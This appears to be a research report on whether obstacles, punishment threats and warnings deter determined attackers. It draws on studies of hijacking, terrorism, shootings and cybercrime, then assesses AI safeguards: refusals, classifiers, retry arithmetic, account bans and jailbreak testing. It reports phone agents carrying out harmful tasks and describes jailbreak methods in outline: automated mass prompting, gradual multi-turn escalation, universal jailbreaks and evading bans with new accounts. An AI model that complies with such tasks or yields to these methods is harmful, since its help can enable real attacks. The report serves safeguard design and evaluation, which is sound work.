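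Ordinary hijackings clearly fell, but part of the fall may reflect people being stopped rather than losing interest. The FAA counted a hijacking only if the person got past the security gate, so its figures would leave out someone caught with a gun at the metal detector. Among the hijackers who did get through at American airports, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.30 to 0.05.

"Success" here means that the hijackers reached their destination without immediate death or arrest. The attacks of 11 September 2001 count as failures under that definition, so it is of little use for studying people who intend to die.

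Failure may also discourage imitators. Dugan and colleagues found that several successful hijackings close together led to more attempts, but a cluster of attempts alone did not. They cite Robert Holden's earlier estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States between 1968 and 1972 led to about two more attempts, while unsuccessful ones led to none. If so, an obstacle that stops one hijacker can also prevent attempts by people who never encounter it. Among terrorists, however, Dugan and colleagues found no sign that success led to further attempts.

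### Terrorism as a series of steps

Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, two leading advocates of situational prevention, argue in *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism* (2007) that terrorists make rational decisions and do not differ fundamentally from criminals. They recommend analyzing each form of attack separately to find out which targets are vulnerable and which tools and weapons the attackers need. Their earlier book, *Outsmarting the terrorists* (2006), devotes one chapter to hijackings and another to the steps in a suicide bombing.

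This shifts attention from the bomber's state of mind to the steps needed to carry out the attack. A person who wants to die still needs explosives, a way to reach the target and, usually, help. *Situational Approaches to Terrorism*, an encyclopedia entry, groups the opportunities for terrorism into targets, weapons, tools and local conditions that make an attack easier. Removing any one of these may be enough to prevent an attack if the attackers can't replace it.

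Clarke and Newman also worked with Perry and Apel on the most ambitious test of the idea, *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*. They studied the West Bank Barrier, which Israel began to build in 2002 after attacks rose sharply during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Because Israel built the barrier in sections, they could compare the locations of attacks and deaths from 1999 to 2011 with the parts that were finished at the time.

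The Israeli West Bank barrier and the security operations around it prevented suicide bombings and other attacks, with little if any displacement of attacks, according to a study abstract that the security technologist Bruce Schneier posted in *Security Effectiveness of the Israeli West Bank Barrier* (2016). Because the barrier was built in stages, the study provides stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. But it cannot separate the barrier's effect from that of the patrols, checkpoints and intelligence work that came with it. The *Handbook of Terrorism Prevention and Preparedness* (2023) attributes much of the decline in bombings to Israeli counterinsurgency and counterterrorism more broadly, and also discusses other explanations. The barrier also restricts the movement of many Palestinians who have never attacked anyone.

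### Shootings that have already begun

An obstacle can reduce the harm from an attack even when it fails to deter the attacker. Greene-Colozzi and Freilich (2024), in *Situational Crime Prevention as a Harm Mitigation Policy for Active Shooter Incidents*, used public sources to study 555 sites of active shootings and mass public shootings. Sites whose preventive measures were stronger overall had fewer casualties, even when the shooter was highly motivated.

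Every site in the study had a shooting, so the results concern only the damage once an attack has started. They cannot show whether strong security leads some would-be attackers to give up or choose another place. The study is also observational, and buildings with good locks and trained staff may differ in other ways that save lives, such as being closer to a police station.

Research on school doors suggests how obstacles might protect against attackers who are not after money. *The Role of Locked Doors and Access Control in School-Based Active Shooter Events* is a study by ALERRT, a police training centre at Texas State University. The trade magazine SDM reports that casualties were three times as likely behind unsecured doors as behind secured ones, and that no attacker in the data defeated a working lock. The failures the researchers describe were mostly mundane, such as doors propped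 open. Someone with tools and a few hours could break an ordinary classroom lock, but a school shooter rarely has either. The Security Industry Association, whose members sell locks, helped pay for the research through its endowment programme.

### Why determined people can still fail

Someone can be determined to carry out one plan without being able to make another. Clarke and Mayhew suggest that people choose suicide when their moral restraints are weak and they have a method that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Many people evidently found gas acceptable but not the alternatives. Attackers can also care about the particular method or target. Given what Bartkus believed, bombing a supermarket would presumably not have made the same point as bombing a fertility clinic.

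Clarke's checklist of what makes a target attractive to terrorists, in slides hosted by the POP Center, includes being iconic and being legitimate in the attackers' eyes, but also being nearby and easy to attack. Making an iconic target harder to attack forces them to accept either more difficulty or a less meaningful target.

Skills can be as hard to replace as targets. A person who has learned one method may not know another, and someone working alone has nobody to ask. Bouhana says researchers have not yet properly explained why so many blocked offenders fail to switch, and suggests that how flexibly offenders think may be part of the reason.

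Removing the poisonous gas supply also gave suicidal crises time to pass, because another method might have taken hours to arrange. This delay probably explains much of the fall in suicides, but such a short delay would not have outlasted the intentions of attackers such as Bartkus and the Finnish schoolboy, who had practised or planned for months or years.

Organised groups have fewer of these weaknesses. They can recruit someone with a skill they lack, study a failed attempt and wait. The September 11 hijackers all passed through airport screening, nearly three decades after airports introduced metal detectors. The evidence that obstacles work is therefore stronger for lone attackers than for groups, though the West Bank study, which concerned organised groups, found little displacement.

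### What carries over to AI systems

The percentages in these studies do not apply to AI safeguards, because a refused request is easier to retry. A person who tries to get a gun through an airport has to travel there and face a police officer, and a failed attempt may end in arrest, so a metal detector can stop them for the day. A user who meets a refusal can reword the request at home in seconds.

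The change to the gas supply also differs from a refusal because it removed the poison rather than blocking access to it. The closest equivalent would be a model that never learned the dangerous material, perhaps because its developer left it out of the training data. A refusal leaves the knowledge in the model behind a filter, so it is more like the partly closed bridges, where the result depended on whether people could get round the obstacle.

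Time pressure also limits some attackers who are not after money. Someone who asks how to operate a gun three minutes before a shooting, as the Florida State University suspect did, has little time to try different wordings. The same refusal is a minor nuisance to someone who has six months, unless something else slows them down, such as a waiting period.

People's attachment to a particular method probably helps AI developers less than it helped the gas suppliers. An attacker may care deeply about the target but hardly at all about which chatbot answers a question, and another model or a search engine may work just as well. Companion chatbots are an exception, since Chail would not have seen a different app as Sarai. If a companion chatbot stops expressing approval of a violent plan, its user may find that approval harder to replace than a set of instructions.

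Safeguards have a better chance of stopping attackers who lack a necessary skill. If an attacker depends on AI for something they cannot do or learn in time, blocking that help can defeat the plan however much they want it to succeed. Blocking it does little against a knife attack, which takes little skill. In the terms of the encyclopedia entry on terrorism, an AI developer controls one tool, while other people mostly control the targets, the weapons and the local conditions.

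A developer might also leave the equivalent of a propped door by putting a strong filter on its own chatbot but forgetting to apply it to the version that other companies build into their products. Testing the filter would not reveal this gap, just as testing a lock would not reveal that the door was propped open.

Hayward's point about thrills may apply more strongly online, because a curious user can enjoy the challenge with almost no physical risk. Developers could test this by introducing a new filter to some accounts before others and comparing how often users in each group ask again, give up or return with a more elaborate attempt. Perry and colleagues made a similar comparison between finished and unfinished sections of the barrier.

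## Do threats of punishment and warning messages deter them?

A threat works only on people who know about it, believe it and care about the punishment, whereas a filter can block requests even from people who don't know it exists. Researchers have tested threats on burglars, hijackers, terrorists and teenage hackers, and the results vary considerably between these groups.

### Being caught matters more than the sentence

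Criminologists distinguish the certainty of a punishment, which is the chance of suffering it, from its severity. In the formula for an attacker's decision, certainty is q and severity is S. The criminologist Daniel Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's 2013 review of the research, calls certainty "vastly more powerful".

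Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and three of them found no deterrent effect from harsher penalties. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun crimes by people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences, but this had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, offending did not fall measurably when people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. In a national survey, young men thought on average that their risk of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

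The other two studies did find an effect. One was in California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. In the other study, a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court fines, the threat of imminent jail worked well even though the jail term was short.

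Nagin concludes that a short sentence can deter people but that lengthening an already long one adds little deterrence. A law that added five years to the sentence for a murder planned with AI would therefore probably deter few murderers, since they already face decades in prison.

Arrest also has consequences beyond the sentence, such as angering family and friends or losing a job. Nagin thinks these may be far worse than the legal penalty, which would help explain why the certainty of being caught matters so much. How bad they are depends on what a person has to lose. A student who attacks chatbots for fun might dread a police visit to the family home, while someone who has already fallen out with family and friends has less to fear from it.

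### Hijackers and a change in Cuban law

Dugan and colleagues' study, which found that ordinary hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors, also examined the threat of punishment from an October 1970 Cuban law that made hijacking a crime. The next table converts the study's coefficients for this law into percentages, as before.

| Hijackings | Number | Change in rate after the Cuban law | 95% confidence interval |
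|---|---|---|---|
| To Cuba | 272 | 34% lower | 57% lower to 1% higher |
| From US airports | 265 | 39% lower | 62% to 4% lower |
| Terrorist | 123 | 119% higher | 28% lower to 567% higher |

The law seems to have reduced hijackings to Cuba by about a third. Dugan and colleagues count this as statistically significant because they used one-tailed tests, which test for a change only in the expected direction. The ordinary two-sided confidence interval in the table barely includes the possibility of no change.

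The estimate for terrorists is too imprecise to be useful. It is also a poor test of deterrence, because at most 37 of the 123 terrorist hijackings could have been attempts to reach Cuba, and a Cuban law hardly threatened the other hijackers.

Even the fall in hijackings to Cuba may not be due to punishment alone. Many of these hijackers wanted a new life in Cuba, which they didn't get if they were jailed on arrival. Dugan and colleagues estimate that a hijacking to Cuba had an 86% chance of success before the law and a 50% chance after it, where success means arriving without immediate arrest or death. So the law took away much of the reward as well as raising the penalty. Governments can take away a reward only if they control it, and they don't when the reward is the attack itself.

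There is some evidence that longer prison sentences deterred hijackers. Dugan and colleagues cite a study by the economist William Landes, who examined hijackings of mainly American aircraft between 1961 and 1976. He found fewer hijackings when arrest was more likely, when arrested hijackers were more likely to go to prison, and when sentences were longer.

Publicity may matter too. American airports began tighter screening in January 1972, but this did not reduce hijackings from those airports. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers were more likely to know about the Cuban law, which was public, and the metal detectors, which everyone could see, than about the tighter screening. This is a guess, since they had no data on what hijackers knew. It is still the main reason to expect warnings to deter anyone, because a warning can make an existing risk visible with little effort.

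### When harsh measures provoke more attacks

Punishment can also make violence worse. *Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) used the same kind of model as the hijacking study to examine six British measures against Irish republicans between 1969 and 1992. It classed a fall in the frequency of attacks after a measure as deterrence and a rise as "backlash". Attacks became more frequent after three measures and less frequent after only one.

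*Laura Dugan*, a profile by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, lists three counterterrorism measures that came before a rise in violence. The first was the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects. The second was a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and making the local police responsible for security. The third was the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar.

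The one apparent success was Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops. LaFree and colleagues count it as deterrence, but that many soldiers can also obstruct attackers, so some of the effect may have been denial.

*Examining Deterrence and Backlash effects in counterterrorism* (Argomaniz, 2015) applied the same method to 1,713 incidents between 1977 and 2010 involving ETA, an armed group that wanted independence for the Basque Country. In 1984 France, where ETA members had taken refuge, began deporting them and extraditing them to Spain. After that, the rate of attacks was 27% higher than the model would otherwise predict (95% confidence interval 8% to 49%). Some of the increase was plainly revenge, since ETA carried out about 50 attacks on French interests in Spain, such as car makers, supermarkets and banks.

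French cooperation may have provoked attacks at first but reduced them later. Argomaniz notes that most experts regard it as one of the main reasons for ETA's long decline. The model also cannot separate the effect of the extraditions from that of a secret campaign in the same years, in which a death squad sponsored by the Spanish state killed 27 people, mostly in southern France.

Studies like these are also hard to interpret because governments tend to crack down when violence is already rising. Spain passed a harsh anti-terrorism law in 1978, during a wave of attacks that continued to grow. Argomaniz adjusted for how close together recent attacks were, but this may not remove the problem. Not every tough measure backfired. Argomaniz found no significant increase in violence after Spain banned Batasuna, a party linked to ETA, although critics had predicted one.

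AI companies probably face less risk of backlash than governments do. According to Argomaniz, repression backfires partly because a whole community sees it as unjust, and some of its members then join the armed group or give it money. Suspending someone's ChatGPT account is unlikely to provoke that reaction in other people. The suspended user might still resent it, especially if the company made a mistake or the message was insulting, so companies have a reason to keep warnings polite and let people appeal.

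### Attackers who expect to die

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many officials and scholars gave up on deterring terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva quote the Bush administration's National Security Strategy, which stated that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". Threats of punishment do largely fail against attackers who expect to die, because making a punishment more certain does not deter people to whom it does not matter.

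These attackers do have a reason to fear arrest before the attack, because it would stop them. Suppose the aggrieved attacker from the first table, with an even chance of success, an effort of 35 and a prize worth 1,000, learns that the police have a 50% chance of intervening first. The score falls from 465 to 215. The attacker is not deterred and still goes ahead, but the possible police intervention halves the chance of success to 25%.

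Someone like the Las Vegas bomber would therefore probably take more notice of a message that staff review violent chats than of a warning about prison. But he might respond by asking his questions elsewhere or wording them more carefully, and the company would lose its chance to detect him.

Some attackers who talk about dying are undecided, as the Florida State University suspect may have been. Punishment could still matter to them, but a company cannot easily tell them apart from attackers who have already decided to die.

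Making it more attractive not to attack can influence people who do not fear punishment. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth, 2012) argues that states should also reward abstaining from terrorism, and compares Israeli actions that punished Palestinians with ones that rewarded them. The formula gives doing nothing a value of zero, but that value can change. Someone who gets treatment for depression, or finds a friend, has more to lose by attacking. An AI company can offer little of this itself, but it can direct people to those who can.

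### Computer intruders who see a warning

People who break into computers for fun are closer to the curious users of AI, and researchers have tested warnings on intruders in randomised experiments. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers solely to be attacked. Only some of them displayed a warning once an intruder got in. The first experiment recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers, and the second 3,768 on 502.

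The warning significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or reduce the number of times they came back. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast connection, perhaps because these are more useful for attacking other machines. The first experiment ran for 131 days and the second for six months, according to *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of the lead researcher.

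Maimon and colleagues call this "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders carry on but limit what they do to reduce their risk. Shorter visits could mean less damage, but intruders could also have done the same things faster, so visit length is an imperfect measure of harm.

In another experiment, *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) found that a surveillance message made intruders less likely to type any commands during longer first visits. Its effect on later visits depended on whether intruders had already typed commands. They describe their results as modest support for restrictive deterrence.

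These experiments make an unusually good comparison because the warned and unwarned computers differed only in the message. Their main weakness here is that nobody knew who the intruders were. Some may have been curious teenagers and others criminals who wanted machines to rent out. The results are averages over all the intruders, and the warning could have frightened most of the teenagers without affecting the criminals.

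The warning also came late, when these people had already broken into the computer, often by using software to guess the password. A warning might work better on people who are only looking into how to commit an offence.

### Adverts for people who want to buy a cyberattack

British police tried such an early warning. Websites known as "booters" sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Collier, Thomas and colleagues report in *Booting the Booters* that a month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that some buyers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online school exam or knock an opponent out of a game. Many of them wrongly believe this is legal.

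From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling young people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, scaling both series to start at 100 in June 2016. In 2017 attacks were growing in both countries, with a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, attacks on Britain stopped growing (a slope of −0.1), while attacks on the United States grew faster than before (a slope of 6.8).

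If the British slope had risen by as much as the American one, it would have been 4.7 instead of −0.1. The difference is a rough estimate of the effect of the adverts, which cost a few thousand pounds.

The comparison is only rough because the police did not choose at random who would see the adverts, and other things happened in Britain at the same time. On 19 December 2017, a court sentenced a British 19-year-old over a large booter called vDOS. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks on Britain then fell by 20%, but only for about three weeks. In April 2018, police in several countries, including Britain, arrested people accused of running another booter, Webstresser. Collier and colleagues found no significant fall in attacks on Britain after those arrests. Neither event seems able to explain why attacks on Britain stayed flat for six months.

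The data also show the victims' locations rather than the attackers'. Collier and colleagues assume that most people attack targets in their own country, which makes sense for quarrels between gamers and schoolmates. The comparison would understate the adverts' effect on British users if some of them attacked Americans.

The effect did not last. Attacks on Britain stayed flat until August 2018, then spiked and began to grow again. Collier and colleagues call the reduction "clear and lasting", whereas Vu and colleagues say the apparent effect vanished shortly after the adverts stopped. Vu and colleagues' description fits the data better. New teenagers discover booters every month, and those who do so after the adverts end never see them. This is less of a problem for an AI company, which can show a warning every time someone makes a certain kind of request.

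Other European police forces copied the idea. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022 by comparing changes in attacks across countries. Vu and colleagues describe the short-term effects of the later adverts as mixed, so the British result may have been unusually good.

Punishing the sellers had less consistent effects. Collier and colleagues found that attacks dropped briefly just after some well-known offenders were sentenced, but not after others were. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% and stayed high for four weeks, presumably as revenge, which suggests that backlash does not require a political cause.

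Police have also tried to make buyers suspicious of the sellers. The National Crime Agency set up fake booter websites, waited for people to register and then showed them a warning. Vu and colleagues found signs in online forums that users felt less safe afterwards, but they could not separate the effect of the fake sites from the effect of police seizing real ones. The combined effect on attacks lasted about six weeks at most. Police could run a fake chatbot that promises to answer anything, though Vu and colleagues point out that deceptive police services raise questions about entrapment.

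### People who look for sexual images of children

Warnings about child sexual abuse material most closely resemble what an AI company can do, because they appear while someone is looking for something forbidden. People who look for this material are rarely motivated by money. Some are strongly attracted to children, and others may have gradually moved to this material from legal pornography.

Google and Microsoft's Bing showed short warnings for searches for child sexual abuse material and also blocked results. The researcher Chad Steel estimated in 2015 that these searches fell by 67% over twelve months. Because the companies used both measures, nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the warnings.

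An experiment with "barely legal" pornography, which depicts adults who look very young, provides a cleaner test. Short warnings that stressed deterrence halved visits to a website offering it, according to a 2021 *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* by NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute. But the visitors were not breaking the law, and they could easily find similar material elsewhere. People who want images of real abuse may be harder to deter, though they also have more reason to fear the police.

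Pornhub tried a less threatening approach on its British website. When people searched for terms linked to child abuse, a chatbot called reThink appeared and directed them to confidential help. Offering help this way makes sense only if at least some of these people are worried about their own behaviour and would accept help that was easy to find.

In November 2026, OpenAI combined these ideas in ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the warnings interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), explain the consequences and point people towards help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, except for specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, loss of the account and a report to the authorities.

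OpenAI took advice from two abuse-prevention organisations, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. It also consulted two university researchers who had independently evaluated messages like these, Joel Scanlan in Tasmania and Caoilte Ó Ciardha in Kent. In its *CSAM guidance*, the company also tells developers to show warnings to users who attempt this behaviour.

The design fits the research on deterrence fairly well. A 24-hour pause is a mild punishment, but it is immediate and applies to everyone the system catches. Those who continue then face the threat of something worse. The design resembles the trial with court fines, where a short but imminent jail term was enough to make people pay. Losing ChatGPT for a day is much less unpleasant than jail, though, so most of the deterrent effect probably comes from learning that somebody has noticed.

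Newsroom America's report gives several results for OpenAI's new image classifier but none for the warnings, so it does not show whether people stop after receiving one. OpenAI estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so the number of innocent images flagged would fall from 800 to about 320. That reduction matters if a flag can lead to an accusation.

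OpenAI could find out by randomly varying the wording of the warnings and counting how many people in each group try again after the pause. Everyone would still get a warning. Some people who stop asking ChatGPT may have moved to another service, so the count could make the warnings look more effective than they are. A difference between two wordings would still be useful, unless one wording simply drove more people to other services.

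### Do warnings teach users where the line is?

One objection to warnings is that they help people avoid detection. A user who gets a warning learns that the system detected the request, and can reword it until the warning stops appearing. They may also learn that the company watches for this kind of behaviour and switch to a model on their own computer.

The intruders in Maimon and colleagues' experiments did not leave when they saw the warning, and they may have shortened their visits because they had become more careful. A warning might have the same effect on a determined attacker whom a monitoring team could otherwise have watched for weeks.

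However, users can already tell from an ordinary refusal that the system flagged their request. A warning adds the reason and the consequences, but it doesn't have to reveal which words triggered it. For example, a company can say that it tells the authorities about attempts to obtain abuse material without explaining how it detects them.

Many users have not made up their minds, and a warning can deter them. Some do not know that what they want is illegal, like the teenagers who thought booters were allowed. Others know but have told themselves that nobody will notice or that it does no harm. There may be far more of these undecided users than determined attackers.

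Whether this outweighs the help that warnings give to determined users depends on the numbers and the harm at stake. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people receive a warning, 900 of them undecided and 100 determined, and that each would have a 10% chance of getting what they want without it. The warning persuades 30% of the undecided users to stop, which prevents 27 successes. It also teaches the determined users enough to raise their chance to 15%, which adds five. If every success does the same harm, the warning is worthwhile.

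If a success by a determined user does ten times as much harm as one by an undecided user, the five extra successes do as much harm as fifty by undecided users, and the warning does more harm than good. The break-even ratio in this example is 5.4. A warning therefore makes most sense for misuse that many people drift into and where one more success would not be catastrophic. The case is weaker for requests about biological weapons, because hardly anyone drifts into an attack and a single success could be disastrous. For those requests, a company might do better to refuse briefly, give no details and alert its own staff.

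The effect of warnings on planned violence is harder to judge. A student who writes about a school shooting may be venting, undecided or already set on a date, and a warning would affect each of these students differently. The undecided student might accept help if the warning offered it. The one who has set a date might switch to a different chatbot, and the first company would no longer see what he asked.

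## Do refusals hold against a user who keeps trying?

A refusal withholds the answer even from people who do not fear punishment, but they can ask again within seconds. A safeguard that blocks 99 requests out of 100 may be enough to stop someone who asks once but nearly useless against someone who can spend a weekend trying.

### Trained refusals and separate filters

A trained refusal comes from the model itself. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to prefer certain answers, such as a polite refusal when a user asks for harmful help. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer does this with a "constitution", a written set of principles that forbids helping with the harm in question. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but it also makes the model helpful, and rewording a request can lead the model to help instead of refusing.

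Adam Hadley's tests of 27 models in *Guardrails Under Test* show that this tendency is patchy. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of answers they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in areas such as operational security, which includes keeping a plot secret.

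Refusals also depend on whether the user asks for an answer or an action. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested AI agents that operate a phone on the user's behalf. One small model recognised 68.8% of the harmful instructions when asked to judge them, but carried out almost all of them when they were given as tasks. On a real phone, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of 50 harmful tasks given in plain language, so a user would rarely need to keep trying.

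A classifier is a program, separate from the model, that checks the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The classifier checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, and can cut it off. SecurityWeek notes that a user who overcomes the model's own refusals does not disable the classifiers, because they are separate.

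Running a powerful classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution. A check based on the model's internal activity, which adds very little compute, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

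### The arithmetic of trying again

If each try succeeds with chance p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting past a refusal, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100. A person can type a hundred requests in an afternoon, and software can send them much faster. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, until it gave a full recipe. Even if one try in a thousand works, 3,000 tries have a 95% chance of at least one success.

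Real tries are not independent, though. A classifier that blocks a request because of its subject will probably block the next version for the same reason. Suppose one user in ten has an approach that works 10% of the time, and the other nine have no approach that works. The average chance per try is still 1%, but after 100 tries only about 10% of these users have succeeded, rather than the 63% expected if tries were independent. More tries would not help the rest unless they found a new approach.

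Some users improve with practice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost a low-effort attacker to break a model's safeguards. It found that for some models, an expert who learns from what works could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests of a given kind. Universal jailbreaks matter because a serious plan usually needs many answers. If a plan needs eight answers and each try has a 1% chance of getting one, the user needs 800 tries on average, but a single universal jailbreak could supply all eight.

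Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model refuses. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) reports tests by Alice, an AI safety company, in which experts posed as lone attackers and used only ordinary conversation. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with dangerous biological materials, and each request seemed reasonable given the previous answer. Klempner works for Alice, which has a commercial interest in such findings. A long conversation can also hinder the user, since some companies close a chat once it reaches a dangerous topic.

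An attacker may not need to keep trying if someone else has already found a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful plans may find jailbreaks and share them. Developers can respond by patching. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks from the internet, pays people who report them, and retrains its systems every 24 hours, so a jailbreak may stop working by the next day.

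### When a failed try can end the account

A company can also make failure costly by banning users whose requests it flags. Let d be the chance that a failed try ends the account. On each try the user succeeds with chance p, loses the account with chance (1 − p)d, or survives to try again with chance (1 − p)(1 − d). A user who survives is back at the start, so the chance P of succeeding before a ban satisfies

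P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

which gives

P = p / (p + d − pd)

At p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, P is 17%. P does not depend on the number of tries, so this limit holds however patient the user is. Without bans, the same user would eventually succeed.

Users can undo much of this protection by opening new accounts. In the next table, we assume that a banned user can do this and has learned nothing from the failed attempts.

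| Chance of success per try | Chance of a ban per failed try | One account | Five accounts | Twenty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% | 9% | 33% |

Refusals therefore limit a patient attacker only if the company also detects failed attempts and makes it harder for banned users to open new accounts. A stronger classifier helps, but someone with unlimited accounts will still get through if any method works. According to Security Management, OpenAI had banned the attacker in the February 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting, but she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT before the attack.

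Banning people at the first flag would hurt too many innocent users. If every refusal in Anthropic's trial had been a mistake, a legitimate user who sent 1,000 requests a year would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful flag. With a ban on the fifth flag, about one such user in 6,000 would be banned in a year, and an attacker with a 1% chance per try would have only a 5% chance of success per account.

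But mistakes are concentrated among people whose work resembles misuse. Anthropic says in its description of Claude Fable 5's safeguards that it expects to block activities such as penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. A professional could be flagged five times in one morning. Anthropic plans to keep blocking such requests until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

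### How long classifiers have lasted under testing

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's classifiers and reported thousands of hours of "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. That version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, so Anthropic looked for a cheaper and more accurate system.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later versions. They offered testers bounties for finding a single strategy that got answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

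| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Strategies that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers spent a combined total of about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Testers evidently differ a great deal in skill or luck, and 30 hours would hardly deter someone who has spent six months planning an attack. The average tester's failure is still reassuring, because most attackers are probably far less skilled than the best tester.

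The improvement from the first version in the table to the last could also be partly chance. If the two were equally vulnerable, the last would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in other ways, such as which Claude model the classifiers protected. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

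Paid testers are also a poor stand-in for attackers who ignore cost. Someone working for a bounty will probably stop when the prize no longer seems worth the time. A strong classifier may therefore discourage testers as well as block them, while a person with a grievance might keep going. Clymer and colleagues try to address this by paying large sums for success and replacing contractors who perform poorly, which should help but cannot make contractors as persistent as someone with an obsession.

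Getting past the classifiers doesn't always yield a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right. Under two of the attacks that had worked against the older classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. A novice who gets dangerous instructions this way may not be able to tell which parts are wrong. But one attack lowered the score much less than the other, which suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

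In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems from several companies, the UK AI Security Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though some now take much longer to break. Between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The first could be broken through a publicly known weakness, but the second required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

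Refusals have become harder to break mostly on subjects that companies have chosen to defend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that breaking one model's biological safeguards took about five hours of effort. He attributed the improvement to targeted investment by companies, not to more capable models. The institute has often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to break.

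Some newer systems have not taken longer to break. In 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six hours for hacking and seven for biology are not directly comparable, so they are not evidence that safeguards got worse.

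Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, illustrates the difference between testing and public use. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours testing it before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to the technology blog XOOMAR. Within two days of the release, a researcher claimed to have obtained dangerous information about chemistry and explosives from it. According to the journalist Eduard Kovacs, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

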